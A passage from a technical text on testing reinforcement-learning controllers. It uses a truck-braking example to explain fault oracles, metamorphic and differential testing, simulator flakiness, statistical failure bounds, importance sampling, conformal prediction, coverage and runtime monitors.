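A run in which the truck leaves the line is evidence against the controller only if a different controller could have kept it there. In the test that handed over the truck at v = 3 and d = 3, one brake failure was fatal whatever the controller did. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) gives two similar cases. In one, traffic leaves a car no way to avoid a crash, and in the other, the ground is too rough for a walking robot to keep its balance. A tester who counts every violation as a defect will send engineers to repair networks that could not have prevented the failure. The test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test result counts as a defect of the controller, must therefore separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

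### Safe states, bugs and faults

Jain and colleagues start from the worst-case value described earlier, which is 1 if the controller π can reach danger from a state s and 0 if it cannot. Writing this value as V^π(s), they define the best value that any policy could achieve:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(s).$$

- A state s is safe if V*(s) = 0, which means that some policy avoids danger for every outcome the model allows.
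- A safe state s is a bug if V^π(s) = 1, so that the tested controller can still reach danger from it.
- The decision π(s) is a fault if s is safe but at least one possible outcome of the decision is a state that is not.

States that are not safe in this sense will be called lost. The truck may still get away with it in a lost state if the brakes happen to work, but no policy can guarantee that. (In the "bad" states of Tappler and colleagues, no policy has even a chance.)

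If a car accelerates towards a wall, every earlier safe state in that run also counts as a bug, including the one 27 steps before, when the car correctly turned a corner. A bug therefore shows only that an avoidable failure can follow. The fault is the decision that takes the car from a safe state to an unsafe one.

### The same decision under three models of the brakes

The controller under test accelerates at v = 2 and d = 8, which takes the truck to v = 3 and d = 5. Whether that was a fault depends on the model:

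| Model of the brakes | v = 2, d = 8 | v = 3, d = 5 | Accelerating at v = 2, d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never fail | safe | safe | no fault |
| never fail twice running | safe (needs 4 cells) | lost (needs 9 cells) | fault |
| may always fail | lost | lost | no fault, because the fault was to start moving |

In the second model, no braking after the acceleration could have guaranteed a stop, though the brakes would seem at fault in an accident report that covered only the last few steps. In the third model, a truck is safe only at rest, so the fault occurred before the test began. If someone else set the truck in motion, the controller is not to blame, however recklessly it drives afterward.

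A limit on the number of failures per run gives the same pattern. Braking at once from v = 2 and d = 8 leaves 7 cells to spare, and each failure uses up at most 2, so the state is safe if the brakes fail at most three times. At v = 3 and d = 5, a single failure at speed 3 is too many. Accelerating is therefore a fault if the limit is one, two or three failures. It is harmless if the limit is zero, and if the limit is four, the state was already unsafe before the truck accelerated.

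A proof of safety carries over from an over-approximation to the real environment, but a verdict of "fault" does not. Extra outcomes in the model can turn safe states into lost ones, so the tester may report a false fault or miss a real one. To avoid this, the tester can use the over-approximation to show that the state before the decision is safe, and a second model, containing only outcomes that the real brakes have been known to produce, to show that the state after it is lost. For the truck, "at most three failures per run" is enough for the first step, and one recorded failure at speed 3 is enough for the second. The tester then doesn't need an exact model of the brakes, although the limit of three still has to be true.

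### From an unsafe run to the faulty decision

The method of Jain and colleagues begins with a biased form of fuzzing. A program runs the tested controller from a random starting state and, when an action has several possible outcomes, tends to choose the one nearest to danger. For the truck, the distance to danger is h = d + 1. A brake command at v = 3 and d = 5 leads to h = 4 if it works and h = 3 if it fails. A greedy version of the program therefore picks the failure. Another version draws the outcome at random with weights e^(−h), and so picks the failure 73 per cent of the time in this example. If several outcomes are equally near to danger, the program can look further ahead until it finds a difference.

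If the brakes never fail twice running, the greedy version finds this run:

| Step | What happened | v | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | accelerate | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | brake, fails | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | brake, works | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | brake, fails | 2 | −2 |

The test oracle then has to decide whether a state on the run is safe. Jain and colleagues' search algorithm, TarjanSafe, does this by trying to build a safe policy from that state. It picks an action and runs the same check on every possible outcome. If any outcome is unsafe, it tries the next action, and if no actions are left, the state itself is unsafe. The recursion stops at violations, which are unsafe, and at goal states, which count as safe because the run ends there.

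Loops complicate the search, because a truck at rest that holds its speed returns to the same state, and a naive search would never finish. TarjanSafe provisionally treats any state it is still checking as safe, since going round a loop forever without meeting danger is safe. This assumption can be wrong if, for example, state B seems safe only because it leads back to A, and the search later finds that A is lost. TarjanSafe therefore stores the verdict "safe" only when it has finished checking the state through which it entered the loop. It detects this point using Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for finding groups of mutually reachable states. It can store "lost" immediately, because the state failed even when the states still being checked were assumed to be safe.

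Fault analysis applies this check to each state in the run, from last to first, so that checks on earlier states can reuse stored results. In the run above, the state with v = 2 and d = 0 is lost because stopping may take 4 cells. The state before it is lost because its best outcome leads to that state, and the state with v = 3 and d = 5 is lost because stopping needs 9 cells. The starting state is safe, so the fault is the decision to accelerate.

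Testers can also limit how often the alternative policy may differ from the tested one. If at most r differences in any run are enough for safety, the state is r-safe. To compute this, let each difference cost 1 and each violation cost r + 1:

$$J(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\, C(s,a) + \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} J(s') \Bigr]$$

Here C(s, a) is 0 if the tested controller would also choose a, and 1 otherwise. J is 0 at goal states. The state s is r-safe exactly when J(s) ≤ r. For the truck at v = 2 and d = 8, with r = 1, braking has C = 1, and later steps add 0 because the tested controller then brakes on its own. Accelerating has C = 0 but leads to a lost state, where J = 2. So J = 1 for the truck's current state, and engineers could repair this bug by changing one decision.

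Some bugs cannot be found with any finite r. Suppose the brakes could fail at any time and the controller pulls away whenever the truck is at rest. The safe alternative is to stay put, which means departing from the controller's choice at every step, forever.

### What the search found, and where it was slow

Jain and colleagues tested 13 kinds of task: five planning problems such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles, four versions of the truck on a line, and four control exercises such as balancing a pole. Biased fuzzing found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes uniformly. The exceptions were the block problems, where no version of the fuzzer found any unsafe runs, and the control exercises, which are deterministic and so have no outcomes to choose between.

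The oracle evaluation used up to 1,000 states from the unsafe runs of each benchmark, with a limit of 30 minutes per state. Almost all states took a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe did best overall, often because it found a safe loop early. Value iteration, the textbook method, nearly always ran out of memory because it builds the whole state space first.

Lost states were the hard cases, because proving a state lost means ruling out every alternative policy, while a single safe policy is enough to prove it safe. On the hardest lost states, LRTDP, an older algorithm that updates its estimates along simulated runs, did slightly better than TarjanSafe. Setting r = 1 made these proofs take much less computation in nearly every case, but a state that is not 1-safe may still be safe under a policy that differs from the tested one twice. When the goal was to confirm bugs, the limit made the search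 take longer and miss a considerable share of them, because it ruled out loops that contain a difference.

Fault analysis with TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and exactly one in almost all of those. By definition, a run that starts in a safe state and ends in danger must contain a fault, so in the other 14 per cent, either the run started in a lost state or the search hit its limits. Jain and colleagues do not report how many runs fall into each group.

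This definition of "avoidable" is broad in two ways. The alternative policy only has to stay safe, so it counts even if the truck never delivers anything. It also sees the full state. If the model contains a wet patch that the truck's sensors cannot detect, the search may find a policy that brakes early for it, and the failure would be attributed to the controller when the real problem is a missing sensor. The analysis also requires a model that lists the outcomes of every action.

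### Succeeding at the harder task and failing at the easier one

With only a simulator, a tester can still prove that some failures were avoidable. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, compare runs from an easier and a harder version of the same situation. State t is a relaxation of state s if, for every policy starting in s, there is a policy starting in t that succeeds whenever the first one does under the same random events. A highway with one car fewer is a typical example, since the driver can simply make the same moves as before. If the controller does worse on t than on s, its behaviour on t cannot be the best possible. Let P(π, s) be its probability of failure from s and P*(s) the lowest probability that any policy achieves. Then

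$$P(\pi,t) > P(\pi,s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t).$$

The tester observes the first inequality, and the last follows from the relaxation. Together they imply that some policy would fail less often from t.

Suppose the truck's brake command at step 2 fails and all others work. From v = 2 and d = 7, the controller brakes at once and stops with 5 cells left. From v = 2 and d = 8, it accelerates first, and the truck runs off the end. An extra cell cannot make the task harder, because a driver could act as if the line ended one cell sooner. These two runs are therefore enough to show that the accident was avoidable.

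This comparison holds the random events fixed, which a simulator does by reusing the same random seed. Eniser and colleagues call such a failure a seed-bug. A seed-bug is weaker evidence than a bug, because the policy that would have succeeded may have been picked only by knowing how the random events turned out. Suppose one route fails 1 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. The first route is the correct choice, but a controller that takes it and crashes may still have a seed-bug, since the second route might have been clear that day.

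The tests covered three games. In the highway game, where the right answer could be computed, the comparison found an average of 553 bugs, against 589 for a perfect oracle, and 71 seed-bugs against 80. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft on uneven ground, and the easier version lowers the surface to give it more time. In this game, 98 per cent of the seed-bugs were also bugs according to repeated runs. A separate search showed that at least half of all the failures in Lunar Lander were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash would have reported at least twice as many defects as there were. That share depends on the tests as well as the game, because the test states came from random walks, which can easily leave a lander with no way to recover.

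If the comparison finds nothing, we still don't know whether the failure was avoidable. Small changes are more likely to reveal an avoidable failure, because an agent that handles state s will rarely fail on a much easier state t. Eniser and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time and tried up to 500 variations per state.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nomos, a language for specifying such comparisons. Its Lunar Lander rule runs the agent on the original surface and on a lowered, easier one, using the same ten random seeds, and requires the agent to land successfully at least as often on the easier surface. Checking the rule takes 20 runs, which makes it a 20-safety property in the paper's terms. If the agent lands seven times on the harder surface and six on the easier one, at least one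 seed must have led to a landing on the harder surface and a crash on the easier one. Each violation therefore contains a seed-bug, but the rule misses some seed-bugs because a seed with the opposite result can cancel them out. Testing this rule and its mirror image produced 3,459 distinct violations.

### A challenger trained on the test data

Differential testing replaces the easier task with a second agent. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, which records everything the tested agent does during safety testing and trains a challenger on the recordings, without further use of the simulator. Both agents then start from the same state, and Delta reports an "optimality bug" if the challenger collects more reward. In two-hour sessions on five standard control tasks, it reported about 2,500 of these bugs per task.

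A higher reward does not necessarily mean a safer run. Suppose the truck's brakes are perfect and the reward favours coming to rest at d = 0 as early as possible. From v = 2 and d = 8, a challenger could hold its speed for one step, accelerate, and then brake to a stop exactly at the end of the line, all in 5 steps. The controller under test stops 2 cells short after 4 steps and needs 3 more to creep forward. Under Delta, the controller would count as inferior to a challenger that leaves no margin. To judge safety, the tester has to compare violations instead. The tested agent's failure was avoidable if the challenger stays safe from the same state.

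He and colleagues provide data for such a comparison, although they collected it for another purpose. They retrained each tested agent on the challenger's better runs and put it back in the situations where the original had failed. The retrained agents succeeded in all of these situations for two tasks, in 90 and 98 per cent for two others, and in 74 per cent for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Since these environments are deterministic, every success proves that the original failure was avoidable. The remaining Hopper failures may have been unavoidable, or the retrained agent may not have been good enough to avoid them. New tests of the retrained Hopper agent found another 106 failures, so it was certainly not safe.

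Delta assumes that the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, two copies of the same agent could earn different rewards by luck, and one would appear to beat the other. For a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, He and colleagues ran each agent five times per starting state and reported a bug only if a statistical test found the challenger better at the 5 per cent level. With five runs each, two equally good agents trigger a report at 1 starting state in 21. A search over 1,000 starting states would produce about 48 false reports, a large number compared with the 88 bugs that Delta reported in the windy version.

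### Failures that come from the simulator

A simulator given the same seed does not always produce the same run, although all these comparisons rely on it doing so. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) call a test hard flaky if it passes in some reruns and fails in others with nothing changed. Across five combinations of driving system and simulator, using CARLA and BeamNG, they found that between 1 and 74 per cent of tests were hard flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one test, the car missed a cyclist on the first run and hit the cyclist on the second. In another, it drove normally on one run, but on a later run it left the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building.

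CARLA did no better in newer studies. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found that over 31 per cent of scenarios were flaky. A larger study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 43.6 per cent flaky in a benchmark of 220 short routes. The requirement not to hit other vehicles was among the most affected. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000, but the driving system and scenarios were also different, so the simulator alone may not explain the gap. One likely source of CARLA's flakiness is its game engine, which runs many calculations in parallel, in an order that varies and that the random seed does not control.

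The tested system can also be the source of variation between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift dispatcher that assigns lifts using a randomised search, so its decisions vary even though the simulator is deterministic.

Flakiness is most damaging to oracles that compare runs. Suppose a failure is unavoidable, except that the simulator's own randomness lets the agent succeed in 1 per cent of runs. If a tester tries 500 harder variations, each with the same 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.3 per cent, and a single success is enough for the oracle to wrongly classify the failure as avoidable. Repeating each comparison helps but takes more computing time.

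Some testers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, reports that 1 to 5 per cent of its tests were flaky and leaves them out of its dataset. This practice tends to remove near misses, because a small disturbance is most likely to change the verdict when a run was already close to the limit. If the simulator's noise shifts the truck by one cell, a run with robustness 2 still passes every time, but a run with robustness 0 sometimes fails. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues instead kept the worst result of several reruns, which uncovered between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once.

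Those extra failures count against the controller only if the real environment could produce them. The collision with the cyclist looked realistic, and a real cyclist and car would also vary from run to run. A tester can treat both runs as possible outcomes in a nondeterministic model, in which case the controller is unsafe in that situation and the tester still has to decide whether it has a fault. The crash into the building is more likely a simulator artefact. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and prioritising failures that occur in both. This filters out the quirks of a single simulator, but it also gives lower priority to real failures that only the more accurate simulator can reproduce.

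## What a set of passed tests shows

A controller that passes all its tests may be safe, or the tests may have missed its failures. If the runs are random samples, a short calculation limits how often it can fail. Let p be the probability that a run violates the property. The probability that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N, which for p = 3 per cent and N = 100 is 4.8 per cent, so a controller that bad would seldom get through. The bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record is exactly 5 per cent:

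$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the run counts for three common targets: 29 clean runs for a bound of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The formula is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for zero violations. (The interval for a brake log without failures reached 3.6 per cent instead of 3 because it was two-sided.)

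Each run has to end with a verdict, so *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) considers only bounded properties, which a finite run can decide. For the truck, the test checks whether it leaves the line before it stops. A truck that stays on the line until it stops passes, even if it starts rolling an hour later.

### Independent runs of one finished controller

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a test suite has 100 entries but uses only ten different random seeds, it contains ten independent runs, and the bound is 26 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

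The 95 per cent confidence bound also requires the tester to choose the controller before seeing the results. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, each of which fails in 3 per cent of runs, and give each one 100 test runs. Any one version has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing them all, but the chance that at least one does is 62 per cent. If the engineers ship a version because it passed every run and quote its bound, that bound no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

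The usual remedy is to finish the controller first and then test it on new runs. *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (2026) does this for a controller tuned for tasks with physical contact, using 512 new scenarios from each of two distributions. Because the procedure allows for up to 256 bounds, each bound may have at most a 0.05/256 probability of being wrong. If 512 runs produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is therefore 1.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for a single test at 95 per cent confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) gets its new scenarios from a statistical model fitted to recorded data, which can generate as many as the tester wants, but the resulting bound applies to violations in that model.

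Engineers also need independence when they combine results. Suppose the truck has an emergency brake, and the main and emergency brakes each pass 299 trials, giving each a failure bound of 1 per cent. If the brakes fail independently, engineers can multiply the bounds and claim that both fail together at most once in 10,000 attempts. But if one wet patch can disable both, the joint failure probability can be as high as the smaller of the two separate probabilities, so the tester can claim only a bound of 1 per cent.

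### More runs in the wrong simulator

The remaining condition is that test runs and real runs come from the same distribution of environments. Suppose the truck's brakes fail 1 per cent of the time in the simulator, and each test starts with the truck at v = 3 and d = 5. The truck then runs off the end in 1.02 per cent of simulated runs, so there is a 36 per cent chance that 100 runs all pass. If they do, the tester reports a bound of 3 per cent on the failure rate.

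If the real brakes fail 10 per cent of the time, the true risk is 11.8 per cent. Extra simulated runs don't help, because the upper bound they give approaches the simulator's risk of 1.02 per cent, which is less than a tenth of the real risk. A typical set of 10,000 runs contains 102 violations and gives a bound of 1.2 per cent, and a million runs lower it to 1.04 per cent. Twenty-five runs with the real brakes would have had a 96 per cent chance of showing at least one violation.

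### Ten thousand episodes per controller

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) applied such bounds in *CORE-RL* to learned controllers that a buyer can run but not inspect. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained four controllers, each with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. An episode failed if the controller did not complete the task or its accumulated safety cost exceeded a fixed budget. They ran 10,000 episodes for every combination of controller and noise setting, and accepted a controller if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5 per cent. The 90 per cent confidence level applied to all the settings in a grid together.

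Without noise, two of the twelve controllers passed. One of them, which steers a four-legged "ant", never exceeded the safety budget in 10,000 episodes, which gives a bound of about 0.04 per cent on that kind of failure. The other drives a simple robot to a goal. When GS and colleagues added random noise to its sensors and actions, the upper bounds on its failure probability were:

| Sensor noise | No action noise | Action noise 0.05 | Action noise 0.10 |
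|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.05 | 40.0% | 40.8% | 40.7% |
| 0.10 | 68.5% | 68.4% | 69.2% |

In most of the added failures, the agent did not reach its goal, but the share of episodes that exceeded the safety budget also rose, from 2 per cent without noise to 15 per cent with the strongest noise on both. All nine bounds are tight, but each applies only to its own noise setting. They also apply only to the particular networks tested, since the experiment used one training run per algorithm and task.

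GS and colleagues calculate how many episodes a tester needs to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a controller fails at most 5 per cent of the time: 45 without a failure, 77 with one, 105 with two, and 2,275 with 100. They suggest that testers start small and add episodes while a pass still looks possible. Using the same numbers for this weakens the guarantee. A controller that fails just over 5 per cent of the time should pass with a probability of at most 10 per cent. If the tester checks after 45 episodes, again after 77 and again after 105, that controller passes with a probability of 17.6 per cent, because each check gives it another chance to pass by luck. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* also checks its test repeatedly as runs accumulate, but uses a bound that stays valid whenever the test stops.

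### Runs that a search has chosen

In the section on generating test cases, a guided search sent a cautious truck off the line on the search's 17th run. One violation in 17 runs is not an estimate of the truck's risk, which is 0.39 per cent per run if each brake command fails with probability 0.1. The search chose each new set of brake failures based on earlier scores, and it would have found the same violation at any failure rate.

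For the same reason, a search that finds no violation in N tests does not bound the failure probability at 3/N. The tools that found no violation in the steam-condenser benchmark did not sample inputs as they would occur in a condenser's operation. Part-X's bound on the share of violating inputs would be a bound on the failure probability only if all inputs were equally likely in operation.

Importance sampling allows a tester to favour dangerous runs and still estimate the real risk. The tester draws runs from a distribution Q in which failures are common, then weights each violation by how much more or less often it would occur under the operating distribution P:

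$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ violates}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here x_i lists the random events in run i, which for the truck are the brake outcomes. Let Q make each brake command fail with probability one half, and start again from v = 3 and d = 5. A typical set of 100 runs looks like this:

| Outcomes of successive brake commands | Runs | Weight if real brakes fail 1% | Weight if real brakes fail 10% |
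|---|---|---|---|
| fails at once (the truck is then lost) | 50 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| works, fails, fails | 12 | 0.0008 | 0.072 |
| works, fails, works, fails | 6 | 0.0016 | 0.130 |
| works, works, fails, fails, fails | 3 | 0.00003 | 0.026 |
| truck stops safely | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| **Estimated risk** | | **1.0%** | **11.7%** |

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 runs to be as precise as importance sampling with 100. But the same 100 runs give an estimate of either 1.0 or 11.7 per cent, depending only on the assumed failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of runs, but not for a wrong P.

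Q is easy to choose badly. Suppose the tester raises the failure rate to one half only at speeds 1 and 2, perhaps because an earlier search found violations there, and leaves it at 1 per cent at speed 3. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 runs includes a failure at speed 3. In that case the estimate is around 0.02 per cent, fifty times too low, and nothing in the data looks wrong. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that an efficient Q often has to cover several separate kinds of failure. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the ideal Q would have no sampling error, but constructing it requires knowing the probability that the tester wants to estimate.

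Weights vary widely in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its events. With 50 brake commands and failure rates of 1 per cent in P and 50 per cent in Q, a run with a single failure almost never occurs in the sample but has a weight of about 7 trillion. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets Q depend on the current state, so that it can make failures likely only where they do harm. The method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling on four test systems.

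### Choices that have no probabilities

Both ordinary and importance sampling require the probability of each event. A nondeterministic model of the truck includes both success and failure as possible outcomes of a brake command but doesn't assign them probabilities, so neither method can draw random samples from it.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds by simulating a model many times. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) points out that every open choice in the model must first be settled by a rule, called a scheduler or strategy. If the only open choices are the machine's own actions, the controller under test is the scheduler. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* applies this by having a neural network pick every action in an MDP, which leaves a purely random process to sample. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural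 Network-based Policies* adds that the method treats the network as a black box but needs an executable formal model of the problem.

If the environment also has choices without probabilities, someone has to supply a scheduler to make them. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) says that many tools implicitly choose among the options uniformly at random. For the truck at v = 3 and d = 5, such a tool makes the brakes fail half the time and reports a risk of 72 per cent. If an engineer lists "fails on a wet track" and "fails on a dry track" as separate outcomes, without changing the truck, the tool makes the brakes fail two thirds of the time and reports 90 per cent.

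A better approach is to sample the schedulers. D'Argenio and colleagues represent each one by a 32-bit number. Whenever a simulation reaches a state with k options, the program combines this number with the state, hashes the result, and uses the remainder after dividing the hash by k to pick an option. Each scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in a given state, and the program doesn't need to store a table of choices. It simulates many runs under each scheduler and keeps the highest and lowest estimates.

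*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) tests an earlier version on communication protocols and a computer virus. To limit the simulations used on poor schedulers, this version gives every candidate a few runs, drops the weaker half, and repeats with more runs for the rest. For one wireless protocol, this took 1.2 million simulations per estimate, compared with 270 million for sampling without selection. In the virus example, where the virus chooses which computer to infect next, the estimated maximum probabilities were within 0.01 of the true ones.

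These results depend on bad schedulers being fairly common. Suppose the truck rolls at v = 1 with d = 19 and brakes at every step. It leaves the line only if 20 commands in a row fail, and about one scheduler in a million makes the command fail in all 20 states. A tool that samples 1,000 schedulers has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. If it finds none, it reports a worst-case risk of 0, although the true value is 1. The confidence interval around each estimate is correct, but it applies only to the scheduler tested.

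A finite sample can therefore give only a lower limit on how bad the worst case is. To get an upper limit, the tester has to examine all the choices, as in the exhaustive searches described earlier, or put bounds on the probabilities and use an interval MDP. *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, by Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, presents the tool modes, which combines scheduler sampling with a technique for rare events but still cannot give an upper limit.

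### Predicting the robustness of the next run

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close each run came to a violation. A bound on the average score uses each run's score, but it can be very loose. For the goal-seeking robot without noise, GS and colleagues measured an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes. Their lower bound on the true average was −278, because the formula depends on the full range of possible rewards.

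Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the rule for an upper limit. Take K recorded scores and an allowed error probability δ, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The next score is at most the one in position

$$\bigl\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \bigr\rceil$$

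with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For robustness the tester wants a lower limit, so the count starts from the other end: the next run's robustness is at least the recorded value in position ⌊(K + 1)δ⌋ from the bottom.

Suppose 19 runs of the truck controller that brakes at once from v = 2 and d = 8 gave a robustness of 7 fifteen times, 6 twice, 5 once and 4 once. With δ = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the next run has a robustness of at least 5 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the position is 1 and the limit is 4. With δ = 0.01, there is no limit, because the rule needs at least 99 runs.

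The rule follows from ranking the next run together with the 19 recorded ones. If the order of the runs carries no information, the next run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It falls below the second-lowest recorded value only if it is one of the two lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 2/20. Ties, which are common with the truck's whole-number scores, only make this less likely.

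The 90 per cent figure applies to the whole procedure of recording 19 runs and then making one more. A particular set of 19 may give a limit that more than 10 per cent of later runs fall outside. The zero-failure bound has separate figures for these two sources of error, with 95 per cent as the confidence level for the choice of test runs and 3 per cent as the upper limit on the failure rate.

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the past and future runs is equally probable, so the order carries no information. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the method as working "without assumptions on the data distribution". That is true of the distribution's shape, but exchangeability is itself a strong assumption. If the truck's robustness was 7 in the first fifteen runs and then fell to 6, 6, 5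 and 4 because the brakes were wearing out, the next run will probably be worse still, yet the rule gives the same limit whatever order those results came in.

*Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) explains that exchangeability has to hold only between whole runs, so states within one run may depend on each other to any degree. The paper also warns against calibrating on a prediction model's training data, since the model's errors are usually smaller on that data than on new runs.

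Simulated and real runs are rarely exchangeable. For example, a tester might record 19 simulated runs of the truck at v = 3 and d = 5, with brakes that fail on 1 per cent of commands. In 56 per cent of such tests, no brake command fails, every run has a robustness of 2, and the rule predicts a robustness of at least 2 for the next run with 95 per cent probability. With real brakes that fail on 10 per cent of commands, only 73 per cent of runs reach a robustness of 2. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) lists changes in the environment, changes in operation and biased data collection as reasons why runs in deployment may differ. Some methods widen the limits to allow for a known amount of change (see "Whether a guarantee holds in a different environment").

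### Full coverage and what it leaves open

A coverage measure is the share of a list of possible test targets that the tests have reached. The list might contain every outcome of every action, every clause of the specification or every cell in a grid of noise levels.

For the truck, the list might contain "the brakes work" and "the brakes fail" at each speed. If the brakes fail 1 per cent of the time, all 100 simulated runs pass in 36 per cent of cases, and only when no brake command fails at speed 3. The statistical bound of 3 per cent does not show that this failure went untested. A coverage report would show it, and a single extra run in which the brakes fail at speed 3 sends the truck off the line.

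Covering every item on the list doesn't produce a probability. For the cautious controller that always has 9 cells left at speed 3, three runs with one brake failure each, at speeds 3, 2 and 1, cover the whole list, and all three pass. But leaving the line takes at least three failures in the same run, and the list contains no combinations of failures. With the same full coverage, the risk can be 0.39 per cent or 37 per cent, depending on how often the brakes fail.

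The noise grid of GS and colleagues shows the same difficulty with real data. The goal-seeking robot passed in the three cells without sensor noise and failed in the other six. The tester can't calculate its overall failure rate from this count without knowing how often each cell occurs in operation. If its sensors never have noise, the robot fails in about 3 per cent of episodes. If one episode in ten has sensor noise of 0.05, it fails in about 6.5 per cent.

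The same robot passed all nine cells of a second grid, which used small bounded disturbances instead of the first kind of noise. A tester with only that grid would have had full coverage and no failed cells. Coverage is measured against a written list of conditions, so omitting a condition such as a sloping track doesn't lower the percentage.

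## Runtime monitors that watch the safety property

Tests can cover every brake failure on a list and still miss a combination of three failures that sends a cautiously driven truck off its path. A runtime monitor continues checking while the truck is in service, reading the trace and reporting a verdict on the safety property at every step. If it has a model of the environment, it can also raise an alarm before a violation, and a shield can replace the dangerous action.

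### Compiling a formula into three verdicts

A monitor has read only the beginning of a trace, so it needs three verdicts. It reports "violated" if no continuation of the trace can satisfy the property, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. A trace with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix, as defined in the first section.

A program turns a formula into an automaton by working out what remains of the formula after each new state. The formula □(d ≥ 0) requires d ≥ 0 now and the same formula from the next step on. While d is at least 0, the remainder is the formula itself, so the automaton stays where it is. Once d falls below 0, the automaton moves permanently to a state marked "violated". The deadline ◇[0,4](v < 1) becomes ◇[0,3](v < 1) if the truck is still moving, then ◇[0,2](v < 1), and so on. This automaton counts down and ends in "satisfied" if the truck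 stops in time and in "violated" if it doesn't.

The rewriting alone can miss a contradiction for a while. For example, no truck can stop within four steps and also never drop below speed 1, but the countdown might not reveal this until the deadline. The compiler therefore checks each state of the automaton in advance, marking it "violated" if no continuation from it satisfies the formula and "satisfied" if none violates it.

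Some properties never get a verdict:

| Property | Can a finite trace violate it? | Can a finite trace satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The truck never runs off the end | yes | no |
| The truck eventually stops | no | yes |
| The truck stops within four steps | yes | yes |
| The truck stops again and again, forever | no | no |

A property is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a verdict. "The truck stops again and again" isn't monitorable. After any finite trace, the truck may still stop infinitely often or never again, so a monitor would report "undecided" forever. "Every red light is eventually followed by a stop" isn't monitorable either, because a missing stop may still come later, and another red light may always follow a stop.

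A deadline solves this problem. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, write traffic laws in the form

$$\Box\,(\varphi_s \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,K]}\,\varphi_t),$$

where φ_s might be "a red light is close ahead" and φ_t "the car has stopped". Their automaton waits for φ_s and then counts down from K. One counter is enough for any number of red lights, because a stop settles every obligation still open, and the oldest has the earliest deadline. As published, however, the automaton allows one step too many. It sets the counter to K in the step when φ_s occurs, reaches 0 after K more steps, and still accepts a stop in the step after that. For the red-light rule K is 2, so a car that stops after three steps breaks the law without triggering the verdict "violated".

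### Warning before the violation

The plain automaton covers every continuation, including ones in which d jumps from 5 to 100. A predictive monitor checks only the continuations that a model of the environment allows, so it can report that a violation is possible, or even certain, before it happens.

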